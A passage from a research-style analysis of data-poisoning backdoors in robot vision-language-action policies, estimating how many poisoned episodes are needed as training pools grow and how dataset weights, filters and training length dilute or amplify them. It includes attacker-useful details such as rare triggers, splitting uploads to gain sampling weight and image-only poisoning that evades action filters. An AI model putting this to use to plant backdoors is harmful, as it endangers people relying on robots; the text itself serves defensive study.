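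Samples within one episode overlap heavily. With chunks of eight actions, two neighbouring frames share seven actions, and their images are nearly identical. The sixty or so poisoned frames in one of Xu and colleagues' episodes therefore amount to far fewer than sixty independent examples.

Bühler and Schutera built each poisoned episode by repeating its first frame for the full fifteen seconds and giving every copy the same target posture. If the frame rate was 30 per second, which is common, each episode would have about 450 identical samples. Three such episodes contain only three distinct examples, however often training draws them. They were still enough to install the backdoor, probably because its response, like opening the gripper, is the same wherever the brick lies.

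The model trained on one poisoned episode did not learn the frozen posture, though with a batch of at least 8 it saw that example a thousand or more times. Perhaps it memorised that one image together with the word, while three images made the word the obvious thing they had in common. Or it may have needed more exposures. Going from one poisoned episode to three tripled both the number of distinct examples and the number of exposures, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

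Tests of whole-task attacks give stronger evidence that repeating poisoned episodes has limited effect. When Huang and colleagues tested the two earlier attacks on OpenVLA-OFT, they trained for 50,000 steps with eight samples per batch, drawn at random from 495 clean and five poisoned episodes. Each episode was sampled about 800 times, so the five poisoned ones were sampled about 4,000 times in total, across roughly 3,900 steps. Yet neither attack reached a target success rate of 15% on the spatial suite.

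Their own method ran for 20,000 steps, so it drew the poisoned episodes less often than the weaker attacks did, unless its batches were at least two and a half times as large. Its adjusted trigger still reached 68.8% with ordinary shared training. The head start from clean training complicates the comparison, but the result makes it unlikely that the weaker attacks failed for lack of exposures. Drawing five demonstrations 800 times each gives the policy no new positions or mistakes to learn from.

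Poisoned data can be varied enough in some respects but not in others. Xu and colleagues' visual backdoor worked on new objects and tasks, but it failed when the trigger was at the centre of the image, and its success rate fell to 85.5% in the opposite corner. This happened because the poisoned frames always had the trigger in the same corner. Neither more passes through the same data nor more episodes with the trigger in the same place would have helped.

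Research on image classifiers suggests the same. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that, for a fixed number of poisoned images, attacks worked better when the images represented the whole range of the data than when they were chosen by earlier methods. The average gain over the best competing method was a modest 4.6 percentage points, and classifying an image is a much simpler task than controlling a robot arm.

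None of the robot studies described here varied the number of distinct poisoned episodes separately from how often each was repeated, for example by comparing ten episodes drawn 100 times each with 100 episodes drawn ten times each. The fixed-steps case is therefore uncertain. To match the exposures of three poisoned episodes in a collection of 22,900, an attacker would need about 213, but those would be 213 different recordings instead of three repeated ones. If variety makes each exposure more effective, fewer than 213 would be enough, and the scaling exponent under fixed steps would be somewhat below 1.

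## Whether data from other robots dilutes the poison

In most of the attack experiments, the clean episodes used the same arm as the poisoned ones, often for the same tasks. A large mixture consists mostly of episodes with other arms, camera angles and ways of recording an action. If those episodes barely affect a backdoor, an attacker has to overcome only a small part of the mixture, and the N in k = c · Nᵃ should count only that part.

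### What the mixtures contain

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) describes the best-known collection, which began with 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that by 2024 the collection had grown to more than 70 datasets and over two million recordings.

Developers train on selections from this collection. Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) chose 800,000 episodes from 25 datasets to train Octo. They left out datasets that had no camera images, whose actions were not changes in the hand's position, or that were repetitive, low in resolution or very specialised. OpenVLA's training set has 970,000 episodes, all from single arms whose actions control the hand, with at least one camera that views the scene from outside. A poisoned dataset that fails such a filter has no effect on the policy, however many episodes it holds.

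Hobbyists' recordings form smaller pools. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on the 22,900 community episodes mentioned earlier, which came from 481 datasets. *MolmoAct2* (2026) uses a larger set of the same kind, with 38,059 episodes of two closely related low-cost arms. These come from 377 people and 1,222 datasets, or about 101 episodes per person and 31 per dataset. MolmoAct2 also uses 74,604 episodes from DROID, which many sites recorded on Franka arms, its team's own 34,500 two-armed demonstrations, and some academic data. The three main sources total about 147,000 episodes, many fewer than OpenVLA's mixture has, but about a quarter of them come from individual contributors.

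### From 320 episodes to a million

Bühler and Schutera disabled a robot with three poisoned episodes among 320 clean ones. Taking that as the starting point, the power law becomes

k = 3 × (N/320)ᵃ

A million clean episodes are 3,125 times as many as 320. With a million, the attacker would need three poisoned episodes if the exponent is 0, about four if it is 0.03, about 170 if it is 0.5 and about 9,400 if it is 1. The 0.03 is the higher of the two values fitted to the language-model fine-tuning results. The table applies the same formula to the real pools, with rounded counts.

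| Clean data | Clean episodes | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera, one task | 320 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shukor and colleagues, community data | 22,900 | 3 | 25 | 210 |
| *MolmoAct2*, community data only | 38,059 | 3 | 33 | 360 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 25 datasets | 800,000 | 3 | 150 | 7,500 |
| *OpenVLA*, selected datasets | 970,000 | 3 | 170 | 9,100 |

These are only illustrations, because the starting point is one training run and the extrapolation covers more than three orders of magnitude. The exponent matters most, since each 0.1 added to it multiplies the estimate for a million episodes by about 2.2. The starting count matters less. If a reliable attack took ten poisoned episodes instead of three, the estimates for a million would be 10, 560 and 31,000.

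In the MolmoAct2 community data, an attacker would need a tenth of an average contributor's dataset at exponent 0, one average dataset at 0.5, and three or four at 1. In a pool of this size, a small group could supply even the largest of these amounts, whereas 9,000 episodes in OpenVLA's pool would take about ninety average MolmoAct2 contributors.

Bühler and Schutera's own projection of about 230 episodes, which they leave as an open question, belongs in the last column. It is slightly higher than 210 because they rounded their poison fraction up to 1%. If their trigger, an odd word in the instruction, had been planted in the community data behind SmolVLA, it might not have reached the policy. Many contributors had left the task description vague or empty, so Shukor and colleagues had a vision-language model write new ones from sample frames and the original text.

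The formula also assumes that more poison can always make up for more clean data. *TrapVLA* reports that, in one set of simulated tests, a larger share of backdoor data did not consistently make a plain backdoor easier to learn. If the obstacle is not quantity but, for example, a response that is hard for the policy to distinguish from normal behaviour, no value of *a* gives the right count.

### Which clean episodes get in the way

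A clean episode weakens a backdoor if training on it makes the policy less likely to take the attacker's action when the trigger is present. In the cup example, clean recordings of the same cup and tray do this to some extent. A recording of a different arm wiping a table in another laboratory has little in common with the poisoned recordings and can interfere with the backdoor only through parameters trained on both.

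Many samples in a mixture provide no counterexamples to a particular trigger. Only 56% of Octo's pretraining data has written instructions, and only 27% has images from a camera on the robot's wrist. Data without instructions can't show how the arm should respond to an instruction that lacks the trigger word, and data without wrist images can't show what a wrist camera sees when the trigger object is absent. RT-2-X, a policy that Google researchers trained on Open X-Embodiment data, drew about half its training samples from web images and text, which contain no robot actions.

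The clean data that contradicts a trigger most directly is clean data that happens to contain it. Suppose a share *r* of the clean episodes includes the trigger by accident. Among all the episodes with the trigger, the attacker's then make up

k / (k + rN)

Suppose the trigger appears by accident in a fraction r of the N clean episodes, and the attacker needs at least half of the episodes containing the trigger to be poisoned. The number of poisoned episodes, k, must then be at least rN. If r is one in 10,000, a set of 320 episodes will probably contain no accidental triggers, and the attacker needs only the few episodes that teach the behaviour, say three. A million episodes would contain about 100 accidental triggers, so the attacker would need at least 100 poisoned episodes. The required number would stay at three up to a pool of about 30,000 episodes and then rise in proportion to the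 pool.

The exponent could therefore be close to 0 for one trigger and close to 1 for another in the same mixture. Huang and colleagues used a blue cup as the trigger in their physical test, and none of the four instructed tasks involved one. A million recordings of kitchens and tabletops would almost certainly include many in which a blue cup appears and nothing unusual happens. Small experiments can't show this effect, because their clean data is too uniform to contain the trigger by chance.

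It also matters which robots the added data comes from. Suppose that only episodes from the attacked type of arm interfere with the poison, and that the required number of poisoned episodes is proportional to their number. If the 38,059 community episodes in MolmoAct2 were the only ones from that type of arm in a mixture of a million, the attacker would need about 360 poisoned episodes instead of 9,400. Adding another million Franka episodes would leave the requirement at 360, while doubling the community data would double it. A researcher who enlarged the pool with other robots would therefore measure an exponent near 0, and one who enlarged it with the same arm would measure an exponent near 1. The Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues resembles the first case, because most of the added clean data was unrelated to the backdoor.

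Related clean data can also help the attacker. In the image-classifier test by Clarke and colleagues, correctly labelled digits helped a backdoor spread to new classes. A robot pool might similarly help an attacker who wants a whole task completed, because the clean episodes teach the policy to grasp and carry objects, so the poison only has to teach it which object to pick. The number of poisoned demonstrations needed could then fall as the pool grows, at least for a while, though no experiment has tested this on robots.

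### How robots share an output

How a policy produces actions partly determines whether data from one arm can affect a backdoor on another. OpenVLA divides the range of each of its seven action numbers into 256 steps and represents each step with a token repurposed from its language model's vocabulary. All robots in the mixture share these tokens. In Octo, all robots share a small final network, called an action head, that turns the main network's output into actions. In both designs, every clean episode updates the parameters that produce the malicious action.

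A policy could instead have a separate head for each robot on top of a shared main network. Clean Franka episodes would never update the low-cost arm's head, so they could not overwrite any part of the backdoor stored there. The Franka's head would never have learned the malicious action, even if the shared network had learned to recognise the trigger. Separate heads would probably confine the backdoor to one robot and partly protect it from dilution, though clean data from every robot would still change the shared network.

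Octo also lets a user attach a new head when fine-tuning for a robot with a different action format. This would discard anything the old head had learned, including its part of a backdoor. The main network would still respond to the trigger, but the user's clean episodes would determine how the new head uses that response.

Normalisation is a second way in which mixtures separate robots. Robots move at different speeds and over different distances, so developers rescale each dataset's actions to a common range before training and reverse the scaling when the robot runs. If an output of 1 stands for the largest ordinary movement in a dataset, it moves an arm two centimetres when that arm's recordings reach two centimetres per step, and five centimetres when they reach five. The RT-X models (RT-2-X and its smaller counterpart, RT-1-X) differ even more between robots, because their developers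 did not align the robots' coordinate axes and let the same numbers stand for positions on one robot and speeds on another. *Open X-Embodiment* notes that one action vector can produce very different motions on different robots.

A backdoor that pushes one arm to the left might push another upwards, or hardly move it. The gripper is an exception. Ghosh and colleagues aligned it across all their datasets, with 1 for open and 0 for closed, so a backdoor that makes a robot drop what it is holding would use the same command on every arm. By contrast, the frozen posture that Bühler and Schutera planted is a list of six joint angles, and the filters for Octo and OpenVLA would have excluded a dataset in that format. Their attack is better suited to community pools of similar low-cost arms.

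Differences in scaling may also protect the backdoor. If the same output means different things on different robots, the policy must work out from the images which robot it is controlling, and what it learns about one arm applies less directly to another. Standardising the data has the opposite effect. Shukor and colleagues found that inconsistent camera names hurt training, so they sorted the views by hand into a fixed order of top, wrist and side. Because the wrist view is now always in the same position, clean recordings from one contributor can more easily affect what the policy learned from another, and a visual trigger can more easily work across contributors' setups.

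Some policies also receive an embodiment label, an extra input that identifies the robot being controlled. Such a policy could learn to misbehave only when the trigger and the poisoned robot's label appear together. The RT-X models had no special mechanism for bridging the differences between robots, but a camera that shows the arm provides much of the same information as a label. If all the poisoned episodes come from one arm, "misbehave on this trigger" and "misbehave on this trigger with this arm" fit them equally well. The clean data doesn't help distinguish between these rules unless it shows the trigger with other arms. Experiments are needed to determine which rule the policy learns.

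### What one arm learns from another's recordings

Ordinary skills transfer between robots through a shared policy. *Open X-Embodiment* tested Google's robot on objects and skills that were absent from its own recordings but present in Bridge, a large dataset from a smaller arm called the WidowX. A 55-billion-parameter policy succeeded in 27.3% of these tests when trained only on the Google robot's data, 75.8% when trained on the whole mixture, and 42.8% when trained on the mixture without Bridge. About 33 of the 48.5 percentage points gained therefore depended on Bridge, even though the robots' action formats were only roughly aligned.

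This makes it plausible that a backdoor planted through one arm would work on another, but Bridge is a large dataset of varied tasks, and a policy would learn much less from a few poisoned episodes. Transfer also depended on the model. A version with 5 billion parameters reached 44.4% on the same tests when it received a short history of images and 14.5% without one. With no web pretraining, it failed every time. If backdoors follow the same pattern, they would transfer between robots more readily in larger, pretrained policies.

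Mixtures can also weaken what a policy learns from each robot. RT-1-X, the RT-X model with 35 million parameters, succeeded in 73% of tests on Google's robot after training on the mixture. The same architecture reached 92% when trained only on that robot's data. The Open X-Embodiment team concluded that the small model could not fit such varied data, since the 55-billion-parameter policy scored 91%. A model too small for its training data might also fail to learn a rare backdoor, so some of the protection from a large pool could come from the policy's limited size.

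Model size is not the whole explanation. Ghosh and colleagues compared versions of a 27-million-parameter Octo model on the WidowX. The version trained only on Bridge succeeded in 43% of 40 trials, the one trained on the 11 datasets of the RT-X mixture in 60%, and the one trained on all 25 datasets in 83%. Octo is smaller than RT-1-X but still gained from other robots' data on the same type of arm, though it also differs in architecture, output method and choice of datasets. Adding robots to the training data evidently does not have to reduce what a policy learns about each one.

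Such results are indirect evidence at best. A direct test would be to poison the recordings of one arm in a mixture and look for the backdoor on that arm and on others. A short search turned up no study that did this, and none that varied the amount of clean robot data while holding the attack fixed, although such work may exist. Recent attack tests use narrow data. For example, Syeda and Elmahallawy use two datasets from the same model of low-cost arm, each with a single fixed instruction.

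Many of the attacked models had already been trained on large mixtures before they were poisoned. OpenVLA had trained on 970,000 episodes before Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it, and one or two poisoned episodes still taught it to open the gripper. Earlier training on clean data from many robots evidently does not make a policy immune. This result does not settle what happens when the same clean data is mixed with the poisoned episodes.

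### How training length dilutes every episode

Even unrelated episodes take up training draws, so they dilute the poison unless developers lengthen training to match the pool.

Developers do train for much longer on the biggest pools. OpenVLA's training made 27 passes through the data, because performance on real robots kept improving until the model predicted more than 95% of the action tokens correctly. Octo's larger model trained for 300,000 steps with 2,048 samples per batch, which is 614 million draws, or about 768 per episode on average. Octo's pool is about 2,500 times as large as Bühler and Schutera's, yet the number of draws per episode is between a tenth and three-quarters of the 990 to 7,900 estimated for their run. An attacker would need only about four to 31 poisoned episodes in Octo's pool to match the total draws of their three. The corresponding exponent is between 0.03 and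 0.3.

There is a catch in this comparison. The training program averages over the samples in a batch, so a single sample supplies an eighth of the update in a batch of 8 but only 1/2,048 of the update in Octo's. Adding up the shares of all the poisoned draws gives

S × B × q × (1/B) = S × q

where S is the number of steps, B the batch size and q the share of draws that are poisoned. The batch size cancels. In Bühler and Schutera's run the sum is 40,000 × 3/323, or about 370. For three average episodes in Octo's pool it is 300,000 × 3/800,000, or about 1.1. On this measure the attacker would need roughly 1,000 poisoned episodes to match the small experiment, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.74.

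The two measures differ because Octo's developers got most of their extra draws from larger batches. Steps rose only 7.5-fold, while the pool grew about 2,500-fold. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on Llama can't show which measure is right, because they kept the batch size at 32 for every dataset size, so both the number of draws and the total share of the updates stayed constant. For robots, the right measure is probably somewhere between the two. Octo's optimiser rescales each update by the size of recent gradients, which should restore part of the influence that a rare sample loses in a large batch. The poisoned samples also keep producing large errors, and so large gradients, until the policy has learned them.

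A policy can also see a dataset many times and still learn it badly. OpenVLA gave DROID 10% of its training mixture, but the model's accuracy on it stayed low, so OpenVLA dropped DROID for the final third of training to protect the finished model. If DROID had been poisoned, the policy would have spent that final third training only on clean data from other sources, which might have weakened the backdoor. But DROID is hard to learn because it is so varied, while freezing the arm or opening the gripper is a very simple response. A policy that does badly on DROID could still learn such a backdoor from it.

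The case for a near-constant number of poisoned demonstrations is therefore strongest when the trigger is rare, the response is simple, and developers lengthen training as the pool grows. The number would rise if the trigger also appeared by accident or if training were not lengthened enough to match the larger pool. Interference from the attacked arm's own clean episodes, such as the gradient conflict that Huang and colleagues measured, would also raise it, though such conflict may be much weaker between robots with little in common.

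Developers often follow the mixture with training on a single robot, which changes the share of poisoned data again. MolmoAct2 has separate fine-tuned versions for the Franka arm in DROID and for the low-cost community arms. Poisoned community episodes would be absent from the Franka version's fine-tuning. In the community version's, no data from other robots would dilute them, if the developers reused the whole community set there. A user of Octo would typically fine-tune the whole model for 50,000 steps on about 100 clean episodes from the target robot. These episodes are the most closely related to the robot's own tasks, and the training is ten times as long as the clean fine-tuning that partly weakened Huang and colleagues' backdoor. A hundred such episodes after pretraining might do more against a backdoor than a million from other robots during pretraining, unless the user's recordings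 also contain poison.

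## How dataset weights raise or lower a small contribution

Most of the dilution estimates so far assume that training draws every sample in a mixture equally often, but developers of large mixtures usually give each dataset a weight and sample from the datasets in proportion to those weights. A small dataset with a high weight makes up a larger share of the training samples than of the data, and so do any poisoned episodes in it.

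### Why curators don't sample by size

Under proportional sampling, every sample is equally likely to be drawn, so a few large datasets take up most of the training. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) reports the shares for eleven of the datasets behind the RT-X models, which total about 350,000 demonstrations. Three of them, from Google's robot, a Kuka arm and Bridge's WidowX arm, contain 88.5% of the samples. The smallest, which shows an arm routing cables, contains 0.43%.

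*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) tested the effect of dataset weights on about 9,500 real episodes from seven domains. A domain is any group of data that gets its own weight, in this case one robot doing one kind of task. Table wiping made up half of the episodes. With proportional sampling, a policy of 50 million parameters succeeded in 64.1% of trials on average. When each domain supplied an equal share of the training, the average rose to 68.4%, and the success rate on the weakest domain, peg insertion, rose from 47.2% to 51.4%.

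The gains that both teams report over "uniform" weights aren't comparable, because Hejna and colleagues use the word for sampling in proportion to dataset size, and Sima and colleagues use it for giving each dataset an equal share.

### The amplification factor

For a dataset d with weight w_d and n_d samples, in a mixture of N samples whose weights add up to Σw,

amplification factor = (w_d / Σw) × (N / n_d)

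A dataset's amplification factor is its share of the training draws divided by its share of the data. A factor of 1 means that training draws the dataset's samples as often as under proportional sampling. The factor averages 1 over all samples, so a weight that amplifies one dataset reduces another. A factor of 10 gives each poisoned episode ten times as many exposures as proportional sampling would. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of exposures, the attacker needs a tenth as many episodes.

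The table gives the smaller dataset's share of a two-dataset mixture under four weighting rules. One dataset has 1,000 samples and the other has a million. The last column is calculated for ten poisoned samples in the smaller dataset and a million training draws.

| Rule | Weight for n samples | Share of draws | Amplification factor | Draws of the ten poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | n | 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
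| Square root | n^0.5 | 3.1% | 31 | 310 |
| Power rule of π0 | n^0.43 | 4.9% | 49 | 490 |
| Equal per dataset | 1 | 50% | 500 | 5,000 |

The power rule lowers the large dataset's share of the draws only from 99.9% to 95.1%, but it makes training draw each of the small dataset's samples 49 times as often.

Weights also change the scaling exponent. Suppose k poisoned samples sit in a dataset of n samples, next to a much larger dataset of M samples, and that weights follow size to the power β. With S steps and B samples per batch,

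exposures ≈ S × B × (k/n) × (n/M)^β

If M grows and the number of training steps stays fixed, the number of poisoned samples the attacker needs, k, scales as M^β. The exponent β is 1 under proportional sampling, 0.43 under the power rule and 0 under equal weights. If the developer instead lengthens training in proportion to M, the exponent drops to β − 1. Under the power rule this is −0.57, so the attacker needs fewer poisoned samples as the pool grows.

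This holds only when the pool grows because its largest datasets grow. If it grows by adding datasets of the same size, the sum of the weights rises as fast as the data, so every amplification factor stays the same and the exponent is the same as under proportional sampling. Two pools of a million episodes can therefore differ greatly in how well they dilute a small contribution. These calculations only count exposures, and it is uncertain whether exposures are what matters.

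### Weights set by rule or by hand

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) weighted each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is its number of samples, because some combinations, such as the harder laundry-folding tasks, were over-represented. If one combination has a hundredth as many samples as another, training draws each of its samples about 14 times as often. Open datasets supplied 9.1% of π0's training mixture, alongside 903 million of Physical Intelligence's own samples. If the open datasets held about 48 million frames, the figure that *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) gives for a similar collection, they were about 5% of the samples before weighting and had an amplification factor of about 1.8.

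For Octo, Ghosh and colleagues weighted each dataset by its size, then doubled the weight of those with more diverse tasks and scenes and lowered the weight of a few with many repetitive episodes. The effect on a single episode can be large. Viola, a set of Franka recordings, made up 1.2% of Octo's training mixture. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) lists 135 episodes for Viola, and if Octo used the same ones, each was drawn about 71 times as often as the average episode among Octo's 800,000.

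Most of that factor comes from the length of the episodes. By Hejna and colleagues' calculation, Viola accounts for 0.8% of the samples, although 135 episodes would be only 0.04% of that mixture's demonstrations. Octo's weights make a Viola frame about twice as likely to be sampled as a Bridge frame. A contributor whose robot records many frames per episode gets the rest of the increase without any decision by the curator.

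The earlier estimate of about 1,000 poisoned episodes for Octo's pool was based on each sample's share of the updates and assumed episodes of average weight. The same calculation gives about 14 poisoned episodes for a dataset with Viola's size and weight.

Hand-set weights also pass from one project to the next. *OpenVLA* reused Octo's weights for every dataset that met its own requirements. Those weights reflected the Octo team's judgment about diversity. *SPEAR-1* (2025) set its own weights for the same collection, including 35% for DROID, 18% for Bridge and 0.5% for Austin BUDS. *TwinBrainVLA* lists 50 episodes for BUDS and 92,233 for DROID. At those counts, SPEAR-1's weights give each BUDS episode about 26 times as many draws as each DROID episode.

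Newer projects take several approaches to weighting. *VLA Foundry* (2026), a training toolkit, lets the user set each dataset's share of a batch directly, so weights of 1:2:1 mean 25%, 50% and 25% whatever the datasets' sizes. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* thins out the largest sources, keeping one frame in seven of the biggest, which cuts 249 million frames to 36 million. It keeps every frame of the Open X-Embodiment datasets. *VLAFlow* (2026) accounts for both dataset size and episode length. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) assigns shares to broad types of data, with 74.2% for recordings of robots handling objects and 7.5% for navigation. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes mixture weights as mostly heuristic and lists their design as an open question.

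*REKI* (2026) has the most elaborate formula of these. Each dataset's weight is proportional to

F^0.5 × L^0.5 × V^0.35

F is the number of frames, and L and V measure how varied the instructions and the camera images are, each relative to the median dataset. To score diversity, a pretrained network turns the dataset's texts or images into vectors, and the score estimates how many independent directions those vectors span. Quadrupling the language score doubles the dataset's weight. The contributor writes the instructions and chooses the scenes, so under such a rule the weight depends partly on choices the curator doesn't control.

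### Weights learned from training

Hejna and colleagues replaced the curator's judgment with an optimisation. Their starting point was an existing method that trains a policy against its worst domain:

min over θ, max over α, of Σ αᵢ Lᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, Lᵢ is its average error on domain i, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The maximisation moves weight to whichever domain has the largest error, and the policy then trains mostly on that domain. But some domains always have large errors, because the demonstrations are erratic or the movements are complicated. More training on them achieves little and leaves too little training for the others.

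Re-Mix therefore uses the excess error, the difference between the policy's error and that of a reference policy trained earlier:

min over θ, max over α, of Σ αᵢ [Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(reference)]

Excess error is the gap between the new policy's error and the reference policy's. It is small on domains that neither policy can fit and on domains that both fit easily, so the weight goes to domains where the new policy still lags behind the reference. Sima and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. On a noisy domain both policies have an error of 0.90, and on a learnable one the reference has 0.50 and the new policy 0.60. An objective based on the new policy's error alone puts all the weight on the noisy domain, while one based on excess error puts it all on the learnable one.

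Hejna and colleagues first rescale each domain's actions to the same mean and spread and sort each action number into bins, so that errors on different robots are comparable. They then train the reference policy with proportional sampling and keep the latest version that has not begun to memorise any domain. Next, they train a fresh policy. At every step, each weight grows or shrinks according to its domain's excess error, and the policy updates with the new weights. Finally, they average the weights over the whole run and use the averages to train the final policy.

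The table shows the result for seven of the eleven RT-X datasets, with amplification factors in brackets. The hand-set weights are those experts chose for the RT-X models.

| Dataset | Share of samples | Hand-set share | Re-Mix share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's robot | 40.9% | 26.8% (0.66) | 42.5% (1.04) |
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% (1.01) | 12.1% (0.49) |
| Bridge | 22.7% | 27.5% (1.21) | 19.9% (0.88) |
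| Toto | 3.42% | 4.13% (1.21) | 16.3% (4.77) |
| Berkeley UR5 | 1.01% | 1.22% (1.21) | 2.37% (2.35) |
| Viola | 0.80% | 1.90% (2.38) | 1.51% (1.89) |
| Cable Routing | 0.43% | 1.56% (3.63) | 0.20% (0.47) |

The largest factor here is below 5, compared with 49 and 500 in the two-dataset example. Across four real-robot tasks with ten trials each, policies trained with the Re-Mix weights did 38% better than those trained with proportional sampling and 32% better than those trained with the hand-set weights. On Bridge alone, split into 32 domains by scene, the learned weights made no notable difference.

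In ProMix, Sima and colleagues run the same kind of search in 11 GPU-hours, using a policy of only 15 million parameters, and add a term that penalises concentrated weights. The 50-million-parameter policy had an average success rate of 76.2% with the resulting weights, 74.8% with weights from their version of Re-Mix, and 70.3% with weights set by an expert. They treat the ProMix and Re-Mix results as equal, given the spread across five training runs.

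### What these methods would do to poisoned data

Neither team trained on poisoned data, so any claim about backdoors here is inferred from how the methods treated clean or noisy data. That evidence suggests three different outcomes, depending on how the poisoned demonstrations appear to the policy.

A poisoned dataset could gain weight because its error stays high. Hejna and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained on ordinary Bridge data alongside a domain of Bridge recordings whose actions they had replaced with random numbers. They used the simpler objective, without the reference. When they rescaled the ordinary actions to lie between −1 and 1, the random domain received 94.3% of the weight because its errors were much larger. When they changed the preprocessing so that the actions in both domains had the same spread, it received 15.8%.

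The reference policy removes much of this risk, but not all. In ProMix, searching without the reference shifted weight towards one domain, lowered average success from 76.2% to 72.4% and cut success on the worst domain from 68.5% to 54.2%. But even the full Re-Mix method raised Toto's weight almost fivefold. Hejna and colleagues attribute this to Toto's unusual action distribution and acknowledge that the increase is not necessarily desirable. A contributed dataset with unusual movements might also receive more weight.

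Under the excess-error rule, a backdoor can itself raise a dataset's weight only if the reference policy learns it before the new policy does. The reference trains with proportional sampling, which rarely selects a small number of poisoned episodes, so it may never learn the backdoor. Both policies then have about the same high error on those episodes, and the excess is close to zero. If the reference does learn the backdoor, the excess lasts until the new policy learns it too, and averaging the weights over the run keeps part of the increase.

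Poisoned demonstrations that look random would be more likely to lose weight. Re-Mix halved the share of the Kuka dataset, which robots had collected autonomously and which probably contains poorer actions. The benefit would be modest, because Guo and colleagues found in a test with random movements that this kind of poison is also the least effective.

Datasets of very simple behaviour can also lose weight. Re-Mix more than halved the weights of Cable Routing, which has no gripper actions, and Jaco, whose recordings contain only three possible actions, because both are easy to fit. It would probably also reduce the weight of a dataset in which the arm mostly stands still.

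A few poisoned episodes in an otherwise good dataset would hardly register. Suppose 1% of a domain's samples carry poison and the new policy's error on them exceeds the reference's by 2. The domain's average excess rises by 0.02. In ProMix, once the weights have settled, the ratio between two domains' weights is

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp((gᵢ − gⱼ) / λ)

where g is the excess error and λ, the strength of the penalty on concentration, is 0.1. An extra 0.02 raises the domain's weight by about 22% relative to the others. If 10% of the samples were poisoned, the extra would be 0.2 and the weight would rise more than sevenfold. On this reading, learned weights react to datasets that are poisoned heavily and miss those that are poisoned lightly, and the direction of the reaction isn't reliably the one a curator would want.

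Filters that remove single frames or episodes have equally uneven effects. *OpenVLA* reports deleting all-zero actions from Bridge. Where actions are recorded as changes in position, that rule would also delete an attack that teaches the arm to stand still. It would miss a frozen posture recorded as nonzero joint angles, like Bühler and Schutera's. Hejna and colleagues also tried a published filter that groups episodes by their images and discards the most typical ones, so it might favour an episode with a strange object on the table. A filter that checks actions would not detect the poisoning in Kalra and colleagues' recordings, where only the images changed.

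Cutting a dataset down to save computation also changes the poison fraction. When Hejna and colleagues used the Re-Mix weights to keep a quarter of the RT-X data, they retained 72% of the Berkeley UR5 set and 12% of the Kuka set. If ten of the UR5 episodes were poisoned, about seven would remain in a pool a quarter the size, nearly tripling the poison fraction. If the ten were in the Kuka set instead, about one would remain, and the fraction would halve.

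### Where amplification stops helping the attacker

A high weight repeats the same recordings without adding new positions or mistakes. The whole-task attacks that Huang and colleagues reran failed despite thousands of exposures. Hejna and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that large policies can memorise small datasets. Some robot datasets have only about a hundred demonstrations, and large policies often reach almost zero error on every sample in them. After that, extra draws add little.

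Raising a dataset's weight also amplifies its clean episodes. If ten of a dataset's thousand episodes are poisoned, an amplification factor of 49 applies equally to the other 990, which are the clean episodes in the mixture most likely to interfere with the backdoor, and the poison fraction within the dataset stays at 1%. A contributor who supplies the whole dataset chooses that fraction, so amplification helps someone who supplies all of a small dataset more than someone who adds a few episodes to another person's.

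Still, a small set with a large weight can strongly affect a policy. Hejna and colleagues found that policies trained only on the mixture failed on their own robots, which differed from those in the data. They then added 25 demonstrations for each of three tasks and gave them 5% of the training weight. In a mixture of 350,000 episodes, that is an amplification factor of about 230, or half that if the two test robots each had their own 75 demonstrations within the 5%. Every policy then succeeded some of the time, even on tasks that differed from the added ones. Those demonstrations were clean, and 75 is more than most of the poison counts in the attack experiments, but a contributor with a similar weight would have a similar influence on the policy.

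### Remedies and their price

Going back to proportional sampling would set every amplification factor to 1. In ProMix, that would lower average success by about 12 percentage points compared with the learned weights, and by about four compared with equal shares. For Bridge alone, success would not drop noticeably. Most curators will therefore want to keep some weighting but limit how much it can amplify any one small contribution.

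*REKI* caps its weights so that training sees no dataset more than four times, which limits amplification. If a run averages P passes through the pool, a cap of c passes keeps every amplification factor at or below c/P. In the two-dataset example, where a million draws make about one pass, a cap of four would cut the power rule's factor from 49 to 4. The cap protects less when the run is short relative to its pool. With P = 0.1, the same cap allows a factor of 40.

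A cap on passes does not make a single episode harmless either. Four passes over one poisoned episode from Xu and colleagues' gripper attack would produce about 240 exposures, several times the 35 that may have been enough for their visual trigger. A low cap could also reduce performance. OpenVLA's final run made 27 passes, so a cap of four might leave some useful small datasets undertrained, although a different architecture may need fewer passes.

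When loading data, Ghosh and colleagues instead use at most 100 randomly chosen steps from each episode, to keep very long episodes from crowding out the others. A 450-frame episode then counts for no more than a 100-frame one. Because Octo fixes each dataset's share of the batch, this cap only shifts draws between episodes of the same dataset. To limit contributors, a curator would have to apply the cap before computing the datasets' weights, so that a long recording doesn't raise its dataset's share.

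A minimum dataset size removes the extreme cases. In the two-dataset example, if the small dataset had 10,000 samples instead of 1,000, its factor under the power rule would be about 12 instead of 49. But a minimum also excludes small contributors, whose data can be valuable. In the community collection behind MolmoAct2, the average dataset has only 31 episodes, so a minimum of 100 would exclude a typical one. When Hejna and colleagues cut Bridge to a quarter of its size, proportional sampling did worse than Re-Mix, and they think this was because proportional sampling removed data from small domains. Pooling small datasets into one group with a joint weight would avoid excluding them. A minimum also doesn't protect against a few poisoned episodes in a large dataset.

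How the data is grouped into datasets probably matters more than the exact weighting rule. Suppose a contributor records ten sessions of 100 samples each, and these are mixed with the dataset of a million samples. If each session is uploaded and weighted as its own dataset, the ten together receive 16% of the draws under the power rule and 91% under equal weights. As a single dataset, they would receive 4.9% and 50%. People split their uploads for ordinary reasons, and contributors to the MolmoAct2 community data uploaded about three datasets each on average. Weighting each upload separately would give a larger share of the draws to anyone who splits their data, including an attacker.

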